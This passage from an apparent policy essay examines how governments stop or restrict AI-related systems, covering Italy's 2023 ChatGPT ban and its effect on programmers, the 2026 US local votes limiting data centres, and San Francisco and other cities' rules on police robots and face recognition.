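Searches for cancelled systems will mostly find those that caused a public dispute and can easily miss those that ended quietly. In China, ministries rarely announced the end of a failed experiment. DellaVigna and colleagues needed an average of four exchanges with each American department to learn what had happened to a letter. Searches for cancelled systems also leave out those that officials should have cancelled but kept.

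Suppose governments run 1,000 automated systems, of which 200 do more harm than good. Officials quietly drop 60 of the harmful ones after internal reviews and drop 100 useful ones to save money. Journalists and courts force them to cancel another 40 harmful ones. A study that relied on press reports and court records would find 40 cancellations, all justified and all due to outside pressure. It would miss the 100 useful systems that officials should have kept and the 100 harmful ones still running.

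A complete register would help to correct this. Since 2024, the US government has asked federal agencies to mark retired systems in their inventories of AI uses. Such a list can show what share of systems agencies drop, including those that nobody protested about. But agencies write their own entries, and marking a system as "retired" doesn't show whether it had worked. A researcher would still need results from both retired and surviving systems to tell whether agencies were dropping the right ones.

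### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy gave researchers a rare chance to measure the downsides of a halt. On 31 March 2023, its data protection authority announced an order against ChatGPT, and Italians lost access the next day. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a mass scale to train its algorithms, according to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It also objected that the company did not check users' ages.

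In April, the authority set conditions for ChatGPT's return. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let them object to its use for training, and ask users to confirm their age. The service came back on 28 April, after OpenAI made the first changes. The specific conditions helped keep the halt short because the company knew what it had to do.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared what programmers in Italy and other European countries published on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, before and after Italy banned ChatGPT. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. The two groups had followed similar patterns before the ban, and the ban had essentially no effect on activities that ChatGPT can't help with, such as adding a colleague to a project. Both facts make it more likely that the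 ban caused the drop.

Programmers also looked for ways around the ban. The same study found that Italians increased their use of tools that hide a user's location, which may explain part of the quick recovery. Such workarounds make a halt less disruptive but also less protective, because OpenAI continues to receive data from people who evade the block.

A later study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used a larger group of more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that the effect depended on experience. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks. According to the study, GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, remained available throughout. The ban therefore shows the effect of losing one tool, and losing every AI assistant might have harmed programmers' work much more.

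*Beyond Code* (2025) compared Italian programmers on open-source projects with similar programmers elsewhere and found that the Italians' output was 6.4 percent lower during Italy's ChatGPT ban. Once ChatGPT returned, their output did not differ significantly from its level before the ban. If a fifth of the Italian programmers had evaded the block and lost no output, the loss among the rest would have been 8 percent.

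The first and last of these estimates are similar when converted to the same period. A fall of one half for two days is equivalent to about 5 percent over the 20 weekdays of the ban, so on either estimate the average programmer lost roughly one day's output. However, the studies measured output differently, and their findings conflict on whether the loss lasted beyond the first week and whether it affected everyone.

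Losing a day's output was a small sacrifice if the changes gave millions of people better control over their data, but GitHub records cannot measure that benefit. They also leave out translators, students and small businesses that used ChatGPT. The ban was short and limited to one country, so OpenAI kept most of its customers, and programmers had little time to reorganise their work. Cruise's experience in California suggests that a longer halt can do damage that outlasts the regulator's concerns.

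### Which mistake each kind of study can find

A researcher needs to know what happened after a deployment expanded to detect over-experimentation, and what people lost when a trial ended or never began to detect under-experimentation. Most studies have good data on only one of these.

| Type of study | Mistake it can detect | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots compared with later national results, as in China | Expanding after results that were too good to be true | Good policies that nobody tried or that failed in unsuitable places |
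| Randomised trials with a follow-up on adoption, as in American cities | Dropping changes that worked and keeping ones that didn't | Harms that appear only after wider or longer use |
| Collections of cancelled systems | Leaving a harmful system in use after warnings | Quiet cancellations, useful systems that officials dropped and harmful ones still in use |
| A sudden ban in one place, as in Italy | A halt whose measurable cost exceeds any plausible benefit | Benefits and losses that nobody recorded |

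The Italian method could also measure what a place loses when its council or voters ban a system, if similar places kept the system and somebody recorded the same outcomes with and without the ban. A ban that covers a whole country at once, or that stops a system before anyone has used it, leaves much less to compare.

An oversight body could check whether it wrongly ends or wrongly continues trials by deciding some close cases at random. Suppose 40 hospitals have tried an AI scheduling system and the results are too mixed to show whether it helps. A health authority could keep the system in 20 hospitals chosen at random and end it in the other 20. Comparing patient outcomes a year later would help show whether ending every trial or continuing them all would have been a mistake. The method is suitable only when the authority can easily stop or restore the system and neither choice exposes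 patients to serious danger.

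## Votes by city councils and the public

In 2026, American towns held dozens of votes on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems and other online services, and voters nearly always chose to limit them. When a vote stops a project before it opens, there is little evidence of what the town gave up. Councils and voters have also ruled on AI-related tools that police use, and they have been more willing to reverse their decisions on those.

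### Forty-one votes in one day

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them. The table uses the classification in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections.

| What the measure proposed | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all data centres | 5 | All passed |
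| Ban on large data centres, or a ban with narrow exceptions | 12 | All passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | All passed |
| Zoning rules | 2 | Both passed |
| Public vote on large projects | 2 | Both passed |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Passed |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Both passed |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | All failed |
| Permission for a particular site or agreement | 6 | All failed |
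| Reviews and hearings for large industrial projects | 1 | Failed |

Ohio held 21 of these votes. The side favouring limits won between 53 and 87 percent of the vote, with a median of 77 percent, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*. Support for the state's eleven bans ranged from 61 to 82 percent. Most of those bans apply to data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. An organiser in Mandan, North Dakota, said her group chose that figure because petitions elsewhere had used it without a big legal challenge, according to Prairie Public's *Mandan group wants data centers limited to 25 megawatts of power use* (2026). The Mandan group therefore based its cap more on legal caution than on evidence about the size at which a data centre becomes a nuisance.

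Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, was the exception. There, 325 of 430 voters rejected a measure that would have required independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*). The measure would not have affected the $3 billion data centre already under construction there, and the mayor said it was not a referendum on data centres (Digi24, *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI*). The mayor and the local chamber of commerce had urged people to vote no. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the measure, complained about the town's wording on the ballot and said that "even I would’ve voted no" (The Straits Times, *US midterms*).

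Reports give different totals partly because they cover different periods. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) covers the year up to 13 November. Its total includes 41 measures on 3 November and six earlier ones, which also went against data centres. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), by the polling firm Redbud Consulting, counts 45 measures on 3 November alone. It includes any measure whose question is itself about data centres, but that rule does not explain the four extra measures. In both counts, Harwood was the only town that voted in favour of data centres that day.

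Like Harwood, Clarksville, Arkansas, voted in favour of a data centre. On 1 December, its voters approved up to $55 billion in bonds for the project (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The two bond measures did not decide whether the company could build. Construction had begun earlier in the year, and opposition appeared only after developers started clearing trees (Platt, 2026, *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center*). Clarksville's votes bring Ballotpedia's total for the year to 49, of which three favoured data centres. Two more towns scheduled votes for later in December. Hollis, Maine, will vote on a 180-day moratorium, and Mandan on a ban on data centres of 25 megawatts or more.

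These results probably overstate how often an American town would refuse a data centre. Residents' petitions accounted for 31 of the 38 measures on Ballotpedia's list in September, according to *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026). A petition needs organised opponents, so a town content with its data centre would seldom have voted.

Voters were willing to change the law to keep data centres out. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) counts 28 November measures in which a yes vote limited data centres and 13 in which it supported them. Voters approved 27 of the 28 and rejected all 13. A habit of voting no cannot explain these results, although *AI’s New Test on California’s Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) reports that voters in doubt tend to reject a measure and that only 35 percent of the initiatives on California's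 ballots have passed.

### Bills, distrust and dislike of AI

These votes decided whether data centres could be built and did not restrict the use of AI systems. Someone in an Ohio town that banned data centres can still use any chatbot, and the town's schools and police can still buy AI software. Most of the work in data centres already online is ordinary cloud computing, although AI is the main reason companies are building new ones, according to WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026). In late 2025, OpenAI proposed a California initiative on companion chatbots, which might have let voters rule on AI use more directly. But the Cato Institute, which favours light regulation, describes the data-centre measures as the closest AI came to being on the ballot.

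One explanation for the results is that data centres burden their neighbours while most of the benefits go elsewhere. Ohio voters told WVXU that they worried about electricity bills, noise, pollution and water use. In Wisconsin, 69 percent of voters (62 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats) believed the costs of data centres outweighed the benefits, according to MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures*.

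Harwood is consistent with this explanation because it stood to gain. Its data centre should bring in about $1.65 million a year in property tax, six times the town's total in 2024, according to Blueconomy's *Harwood, l’unica città americana che ha detto sì ai data center*. That is more than $1,700 per resident. One man said he came to support the project after the local electricity cooperative assured him that bills would not rise. He said he did not like data centres or AI but thought the project was good for the town.

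Higher electricity bills are a weaker reason for a local ban than for a statewide one. If data centres raise electricity prices across Ohio, residents of a town that bans them still pay more when one opens in the next county, and the town collects none of the tax revenue from it. Noise, water use and lost farmland are more local, so a town can do more about them by itself.

Many voters also distrusted the officials who would manage the projects. The best evidence comes from Independence, Missouri, where the council gave a data-centre developer more than $6 billion in tax breaks in March 2026 and the city then blocked a petition for a public vote. One of the councillors who supported the tax breaks had led her opponent by more than 17 points in the February mayoral primary, but she lost the April election to him by more than 20, according to KBIA's *After these Independence councilmembers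 supported an AI data center, voters ousted them* (2026). The winner had eventually backed the data centre too, but he had promised more openness and signed the petition.

Voters in Ottawa, Kansas, approved a ban after the city had already ended its contract with a data-centre developer, so the ban restrained future councils rather than stopping a live project. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, approved a ban and recalled three city commissioners on the same day. Harwood's measure failed, although residents had reason to distrust the city government. The mayor had signed a confidentiality agreement with the developer, and residents learned of the project only about three weeks before construction began.

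The scope of a measure may also have mattered. A measure in Perry, Ohio, that set conditions only for data centres won 87 percent support. Grove City's measure, which required a public vote on very large developments of every kind, won 54.6 percent. Harwood's failed measure also covered other industries, so some voters may have feared losing businesses they wanted.

Dislike of AI itself is harder to isolate. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that 56 percent of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centres, so it is unclear which of them mattered to voters. The importance voters gave the issue also depended on how pollsters asked. The Cato Institute notes that fewer than 1 percent of people chose AI and data centres as their single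 most important issue in a New York Times/Siena poll in October. The two results are compatible, because people can consider an issue a major factor and still rank many others above it.

NBC's pollsters also asked voters in some states whether AI would hurt society. In Ohio, 58 percent agreed, as did 56 percent in Texas and 55 percent in Mississippi. *How Data Centers Can Survive Future Elections* (Rosado, 2026) reports that 76 percent nationally opposed a data centre in their neighbourhood. If opinion in those states is close to the national average, at least 18 percent of voters opposed a local data centre without expecting AI to hurt society, though dislike of AI could still explain much of the opposition.

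Earlier surveys found slightly less opposition. In September, 72 percent of voters told Quinnipiac University they would oppose a new data centre in their community, The Straits Times reports. Gallup found 70 percent opposed in May, up from 47 percent in late 2025, according to Xataka's *EEUU ha votado en masa contra los centros de datos*. An October poll of Ohio adults found 55 percent against data centres in their own communities and 57 percent in favour of legal restrictions and caps on the largest ones, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). The similar shares suggest that many people want limits everywhere, not just near home. None of these reports gives sample sizes, so small differences between the polls mean little.

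Local costs and distrust are better supported explanations than dislike of AI, because each can explain a case that dislike of AI cannot. Harwood's convert disliked AI and still sided with the data centre, while voters in Independence punished councillors but chose a mayor who supported the same project. Many voters probably had all three reasons, though, and a yes-or-no vote doesn't show how much each one mattered.

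### What the measures do to learning

A moratorium keeps the choice open. The three in Maine last six months, after which each town must decide again. The delay is useful only if someone uses it to learn more. Bills for statewide moratoriums in New Hampshire, New York, Oklahoma and Vermont would have required state agencies to study the effects of data centres, according to The Pitch's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026).

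O'Shea Becker reports in *Citizen-led effort ends in landslide win for Ottawa hyperscale data center ban* that about 72 percent of voters in Ottawa, Kansas, approved a ten-year ban on data centres above 25 megawatts. Only another public vote can change the ban before it expires. Supporters said it gave them time to get answers and write guidelines, but that should take far less than ten years. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes another ten-year ban in Kansas, which covers data centres using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day and which only voters can reverse.

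At least ten of Ohio's eleven bans could last even longer, because they amend town charters, which a council cannot change without voters' approval, and WVXU lists no end date for any of them. Conserve Ohio, a campaign group that worked on the charter amendments, wants the state constitution to ban data centres above 25 megawatts. Austin Baurichter, one of its organisers, said the group would accept no less than a full 12-month moratorium, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026).

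A long ban can be reasonable if residents don't trust their council. Suppose a data centre has a 40 percent chance of making a town better off by one unit a year and a 60 percent chance of making it worse off by the same amount. After two years, results from other towns will show which is true. Over the following eight years, a council that follows the evidence will gain the town 3.2 units on average, because it will build only if the results are good. A council that approves the project regardless will lose the town 1.6 units on average. A ten-year ban produces no gain or loss. Residents should therefore prefer the ban if they think the chance that the council will follow the evidence is less than one in three. If voters could easily repeal the ban after two years, it would be worth having even if they trusted the council more.

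A town that bans data centres can still see how they affect its neighbours' bills, wells and tax receipts. Ohio has more than 200 data-centre projects planned or under construction, and most of those with permits will go ahead. But if every town waited for the others, as each of the ten hospitals was tempted to do, there would be no new results to watch. A town that wants to use its neighbours' results should set a date for reviewing its ban and decide beforehand which results would justify lifting it.

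Perry's measure leaves more room for a trial. A developer that wants tax incentives must first post a bond to back its promises on jobs and tax revenue. The bond makes those promises easier to believe because the developer already has money at stake. Industry representatives told WVXU that they prefer rules like these to bans and hope to persuade towns to lift their bans.

### Police robots, surveillance and face recognition

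City governments have more say over police tools than over robotaxis, which California approved against San Francisco's objections. On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's council, voted 8–3 to let police use robots to deliver potentially lethal explosives in extreme emergencies. The robots involve little AI because officers steer them by remote control. On 6 December, in a second vote that is normally a formality, the board instead barred lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

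Nobody had used or tested a robot in this way during the week between the votes. The supervisors had faced protests and national criticism, from which they learned what residents would accept but not how the robots would perform. The board gave up very little learning by reversing its vote, since the police might have waited years for an emergency that called for such a robot, and the board could still restore the permission later.

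In March 2024, about 54 percent of San Francisco voters approved Proposition E, which loosened control over police surveillance tools. Since 2019, police had needed approval from the Board of Supervisors before using a new one. Proposition E lets them use a tool for a year before submitting a policy for it, and keep using it afterwards unless the board rejects the policy. Supporters campaigned mainly on crime, not on pilot results. The board could learn a good deal from the year of use, but only if police record outcomes that it can compare with those in places without the tool.

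In 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its agencies from using face recognition, software that matches a face in an image against a database. Several governments have also loosened their limits on it since then. New Orleans passed a ban in December 2020, then in July 2022 allowed police to use the software when investigating violent crimes. Virginia almost entirely barred local police from using it in 2021, and a year later permitted it for certain purposes. California's three-year moratorium on face recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023, and the legislature did not renew it.

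Of these changes, Virginia's made the most direct use of evidence about the technology. Its new law required software that had scored at least 98 percent for accuracy in federal tests. This is learning by waiting, although police often have worse images than a laboratory does. In New Orleans, crime had risen while the police force shrank, which can also be a sound reason to reverse a ban. When catching an offender becomes more valuable, the cutoff belief falls, so a council may sensibly allow a tool it once refused even if it has learned nothing new about the tool.

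New Orleans required its police to report their face-recognition searches to the council. Politico examined those records in 2023 and found that most searches had failed to identify a suspect, which the city could not have learned under a complete ban. But the records left out much of how police used the technology. In 2025, the Washington Post revealed that for about two years officers had received live alerts from a private network of face-recognition cameras, outside the council's rules.

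These reversals weaken Fernandez and Rodrik's argument that refusals last because they produce no new evidence. A refusal can end because circumstances change or another government tries the technology first. The data-centre bans will probably be harder to loosen than the police rules, because a council or legislature could change most of the police rules by itself.

### Did voters try too little?

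How much society loses when a town refuses a worthwhile data centre depends partly on whether the developer can build it elsewhere. Suppose a data centre would cost a town's residents $1 million a year, after tax receipts, and bring people elsewhere $3 million. It is worth building overall, but the residents will vote against it. If the developer can build in a similar town for an extra $200,000 a year, the refusal costs society only that amount. If every suitable town refuses, society loses the full $2 million. Paying the residents more than $1 million a year could leave everyone better off. Some developers already make smaller payments. Google is paying Cedar Rapids, Iowa, $400,000 a year for 15 years to compensate for noise and land use, according to Rosado.

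We cannot tell from the November results whether towns made this mistake for the reasons the voting models give, such as fear of being outvoted later or doubt about who will gain. Someone who expects higher bills and no job from a data centre will vote against it even without that fear or doubt. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar towns with and without data centres. They often do this with places where a measure narrowly passed or failed, but only two of Ohio's 21 restrictions won with less than 55 percent, and none failed.

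There is also a democratic objection to calling these votes mistakes. Residents may refuse a risk that a company wants to impose on them without showing that their refusal maximises everyone's welfare, just as a patient does nothing wrong by declining to join a drug trial, even if the trial would have helped thousands of people. The Cato Institute worries about the economic cost of the bans but still holds that local communities are best placed to make these decisions, including decisions to refuse.

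That objection is persuasive when a risk falls mainly on the people who vote, as noise and water shortages do. It means "under-experimentation", as defined here, measures the overall loss from a refusal, not whether the voters had a right to refuse. The objection is less persuasive when a refusal pushes the same burden onto a town with less power to resist, or denies outsiders something they badly need.

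A majority vote is also a poor substitute for each person's consent. Kristin Wade, who helped gather signatures for a January 2027 vote on data centres in Coweta County, Georgia, told CBS News Atlanta that she would rather not have an outright ban and objected mainly to building on conservation land (*Coweta County data center referendum petition moves to special election*). The measure would ban data centres throughout the county, including on industrial land whose owners might welcome one. A majority can also impose risks on people who voted no. San Francisco's Proposition E, which passed with 54 percent of the vote, let police try new surveillance tools on everyone in the city.
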